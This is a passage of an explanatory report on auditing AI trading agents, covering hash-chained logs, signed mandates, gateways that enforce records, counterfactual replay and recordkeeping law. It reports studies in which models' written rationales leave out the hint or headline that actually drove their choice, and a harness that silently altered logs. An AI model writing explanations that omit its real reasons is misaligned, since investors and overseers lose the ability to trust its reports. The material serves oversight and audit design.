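| Monitored? | Yes. The agent reconsidered the holding within minutes of Thursday's opening. | Yes |

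Judged on the full record, the decision looks proper despite the poor result. The shares never traded between $13.50, the price at which the agent had to reconsider, and Thursday's opening price, so closer monitoring would not have avoided the loss.

Without the snapshot, the tool calls still show that the agent requested the accounts, but the download may have stopped after the first page. The reviewer can get the accounts from the company's website and confirm that revenue rose 9%, as the agent claimed, but the agent may have taken the figure from a news story or guessed it.

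Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that if two possible histories would leave the same records, but the right answer differs between them, a reviewer who relies only on those records must call the question undecidable. Here, a complete download and a broken one could both have led to this rationale and order.

Zhao also warns against reporting a missing record as a violation. Losing the snapshot is a fault in the operator's record-keeping, and the reviewer should report it separately from the verdict on the trade. AStockArena combined missing records with violations in its headline figures. Other missing records would prevent other checks, such as the opening account balance, without which nobody could work out that $18,000 was 18% of the account.

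### Tamper evidence

An operator who fears a lawsuit has a reason to alter the record. Suppose the price had really been 40 minutes old, and the operator wants to change that to two minutes. Five steps make such a change easier to detect:

1. **Hash each entry.** A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches the first.
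2. **Chain the entries.** Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, the formula is roughly hash *n* = SHA-256(hash *n* − 1, *n*, entry *n*). If the operator edits entry 7, its hash no longer matches the one stored with entry 8.
3. **Sign the latest hash.** The operator signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This ties the record to whoever held the key.
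4. **Add a trusted timestamp.** An outside service signs the hash together with the time, which proves that this version existed by then.
5. **Store the hash elsewhere.** Someone outside the operator's control keeps a copy.

The operator could edit entry 7, recalculate every later hash and sign the new chain, which would pass every internal check. A copy of the original last hash held outside the operator's systems would expose the change, because the new last hash would not match it. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, a log that stays within the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

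These steps protect an entry only once it is in the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by altering the harness of aider, a coding agent. The harness is the software that runs the model, calls its tools and writes the log. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

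Records can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the unmodified coding agent SWE-agent rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections. People reading the logs often miss such problems. A panel of human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the records that Dai and colleagues had altered and 10% of the unaltered ones. The AI reader with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones.

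A second log, kept outside the harness, recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests used coding tasks, but the method suits trading well because other companies already keep parts of the record. The broker has the orders and fills, the data supplier may have a log of what it sent, and the model's supplier may have the prompts and replies.

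An independent list of orders also lets a reviewer test broader claims, such as that the investor approved every order above $15,000. If the log of approvals is complete, one unapproved order above that amount on the broker's list disproves the claim. Proving it requires a complete list of orders, and the agent's own log may omit some.

### Signed mandates

The investor's approval is useful evidence because it specifies the number of shares and the maximum price. Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in the chat window. But the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the firm's claim is false. A note in the agent's log that "the investor approved" would be similarly weak evidence, because the agent wrote it and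 it doesn't show what she approved.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, turns a shopper's permission into signed digital documents called mandates. If she is present, the shop signs a cart listing the goods and the price, and she signs it before the agent pays. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as the product, the highest price and an expiry date. The bank or card network receives a further document showing that an agent was involved.

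The protocol is for shopping, but a broker could use the same idea. The investor could sign a mandate that caps each company at 20% and expires in December, and the broker could check every order against it. A valid signature proves that somebody with her key accepted those exact terms and that nobody has changed them since, but not that she understood them or that the purchase was wise. If she had signed a 90% cap without thinking, an $85,000 order for one company's shares would still carry a valid signature.

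Signed terms would narrow many disputes but not end them. Mondaq calls the hardest cases "misauthorized", meaning that the customer delegated something to a genuine agent but says the purchase was not what she meant. The customer, the merchant, the payment company and the agent's platform may each have a plausible account but only part of the record.

### Three recent designs

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses records that are genuine but don't belong together. For example, an agent might claim that revenue rose 9% and cite a real page from the wrong year's accounts. The paper's receipts link each claim to the exact passage it is based on, the document version, and the steps the agent had taken by then.

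The researchers made 1,280 swaps between claims, sources and runs, and checking the receipts revealed 1,275 of them. When they moved a receipt from one claim to another, the combined receipt revealed the swap 99% of the time, compared with 18% for a citation and a separate log. Creating and checking a receipt took less than a millisecond.

A receipt can be valid even when the passage does not support the claim. When Hu and colleagues paired claims with passages that used similar words but did not support them, a simple word-matching test accepted all 16 pairs. In a separate set of 384 examples, a stricter test reduced the share of unsupported claims accepted from 32% to 7%. The design also assumes that the software writing the record is honest, an assumption that Dai and colleagues' experiments call into question.

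*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system that is designed to prevent unrecorded actions. The agent can only propose an action, and a gateway checks the proposal against a contract that sets out what the agent may do. A separate program holds the passwords needed to act, including the broker password, so the agent cannot place an unrecorded trade itself. That program carries out an action only after it gets confirmation that the action is on record.

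Rhodes and Kang's prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per task, which is trivial for an agent that thinks for several seconds. It rejected every record in which they had bypassed the gateway or altered the history, over 10,000 trials of each. They say the design guaranteed this result, so the tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it would resist a skilled attacker. Both work for the company that built the prototype, which ran on a single machine. They also say that a valid record does not show whether an authorised action is wise.

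A complete record can be too long for anyone to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a graph that links an agent's conclusions to the files, actions and checks behind them, so a reviewer can start from a claim and work backwards. In one of the paper's two case studies, the agent reported a single successful test of some new code. The graph showed that the agent had run two rounds of tests, and which behaviour each had covered. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the graph makes reviewers faster or more accurate. An AI model draws the links, so some may be wrong, but reviewers can still consult the original records.

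### Why a rationale is weak evidence of cause

All of these designs can preserve a rationale, but they cannot show that it describes what produced the trade. Researchers test whether a model's explanations match what caused its answers by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, so an honest explanation should mention it.

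In a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models with publicly available weights, which mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Models mentioned hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%.

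The tests show that a model can write a sensible explanation that omits the decisive influence, but the rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Exam questions also differ from trades, and newer models may do better.

By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. An operator should therefore save the private reasoning, if the supplier makes it available, as well as the finished memo.

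An agent can explain its reasons accurately and still make a bad decision. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents whose only reason for accepting a deal was the other side's made-up claim of scarcity. The agents cited the claim correctly in their explanations, so a check of the citations found nothing wrong.

Rationales can still be useful. Young mentions an argument by Baker and colleagues that even incomplete written reasoning can help people monitor a model. A rationale is probably better at revealing misconduct than at clearing an agent of it. If an agent writes that it is buying because of a confidential tip, the reviewer has a strong reason to investigate, but a respectable explanation does little to show that the agent acted properly.

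### Replaying the decision with changed inputs

A replay can test a cause directly. The reviewer reruns the model on the saved inputs with one item removed and sees whether the decision changes. Suppose the reviewer does this for the pump maker, with 50 runs for each set of inputs. These numbers are also invented.

| Inputs | Runs in which the agent bought |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent saw on Monday | 41 of 50 (82%) |
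| Without the figure for revenue growth | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Without the headline calling the shares a bargain | 12 of 50 (24%) |

Removing the headline, which the agent never mentioned in its rationale, cuts the purchase rate by 58 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16. Removing the revenue figure, which the agent did mention, changes the rate by only 2 points, but the margin of error is about 15, so the figure may still have had a modest influence.

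This complicates the earlier answer on reasoning. The facts still supported the purchase, so the trade would probably pass the "reasonably competent adviser" test from the XY case. But an investor deciding whether to keep the agent has reason to worry, because the next headline may be wrong.

*Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) studied models that were predicting real investors' trades. Recent trading strongly influenced whether a model predicted a trade, while its choice of asset was much more sensitive to the evidence it was given. A reviewer should therefore test separately why the agent traded and why it picked that share.

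A replay shows what the model tends to do with certain inputs, but it cannot prove what happened in a particular run. Most models generate text partly at random, and small numerical differences between computers can change an answer even when the randomness setting is zero. The supplier may also have updated or withdrawn the model. A single rerun therefore proves very little, as the inconsistent Qwen models in DXRG's test showed.

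A live source causes another problem because its data will have changed since the decision. Rhodes and Kang's method therefore gives the agent the saved responses instead of querying the source again. The method cannot replay a decision properly if the agent used data that nobody saved, so losing the input snapshot rules out this test too.

### What the law requires firms to keep

Existing law covers orders and fills much better than it covers an AI agent's inputs and reasoning.

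| Rule | Who must keep records | What, and for how long | Does it cover a trading agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers and dealers | Order records and business communications for three years; main ledgers for six | Its orders, yes; the reasoning of a customer's outside agent, probably not |
| MiFID II and its companion regulation, MiFIR | EU investment firms | Orders, transactions and related client communications for five years | Yes for orders by a firm's own agent; a private investor has no such duty |
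| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs of events, for at least six months | Usually not, because trading is not on the list of high-risk uses |

Rule 17a-4 also deals with tampering. It once required brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite. Since May 2023 they have been able to use a system with an audit trail instead, as long as it can recreate the original record after a change or deletion. The rule protects records in storage, but like a hash chain, it cannot correct an entry that was false from the start.

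Under EU trading rules that have applied since January 2018, regulators can ask firms to keep client communications for seven years instead of five. Firms' transaction reports must also identify the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision, so a regulator can tell which agent to examine but not why it bought. High-frequency trading firms must keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancellations.

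The AI Act's logging duties have not started. According to Zhao, after this year's amendments they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The listed financial uses are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. An agent that only trades shares is therefore normally outside these duties, although one that also decided who could borrow might be covered. Zhao adds that Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards that could specify this were still unfinished in September 2026.

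In most cases, no specific rule requires an operator to save the price the agent saw or the headline that influenced its choice. FINRA's suggestion to store prompts and outputs is not binding. An investor who wants those records should ask for them in the contract.

### Privacy, cost and legal exposure

A full record can contain far more than the trade. An agent on Robinhood can read all its owner's accounts there, so a snapshot of its inputs may include balances unrelated to the pump maker. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting access, collecting only what the review needs and limiting how long it is kept.

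Operators can delete private material without breaking the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each entry's hash covers a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase old content, keep the fingerprint, and still prove the time and outcome of each decision. But after the erasure, a reviewer no longer has the input snapshot and again can't tell whether the agent was informed.

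Storage cost is rarely a good reason to delete records early. Rhodes and Kang estimate that 10,000 tasks a day would produce about 330 megabytes of compressed records in 30 days. Saving the inputs could add 10 to 100 times as much, or 3 to 33 gigabytes. At a typical cloud price of about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing the larger amount would cost less than a dollar a month. Paying skilled people to read the records costs far more, but they need to read only the records of the trades they review.

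The risk of a lawsuit is a stronger reason for an operator to keep fewer records. A customer who sues can usually demand the relevant ones, and one careless line in a log may do more harm than the loss. But the same records can also protect the operator. XY defended its advice with documents from years before the crash, and the full record of the pump-maker trade would help its operator in the same way. If an operator destroys records once a lawsuit is likely, a court may also assume that they would have hurt its case.

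The retention period should therefore match the time a customer has to bring a claim. For breach of contract in England, that is usually six years, far longer than the AI Act's six months. The operator should leave out unrelated accounts from the start, encrypt the inputs it keeps, and erase them when the period ends.

The contract should also state who has the burden of proof when a record is missing. The operator controls the log and the investor cannot recreate it, so a fair clause would require the operator to prove that the agent was informed if the operator cannot produce the snapshot. This would give the operator a good reason to keep the snapshot without making it pay for every loss, because it could still use the data supplier's log as proof.
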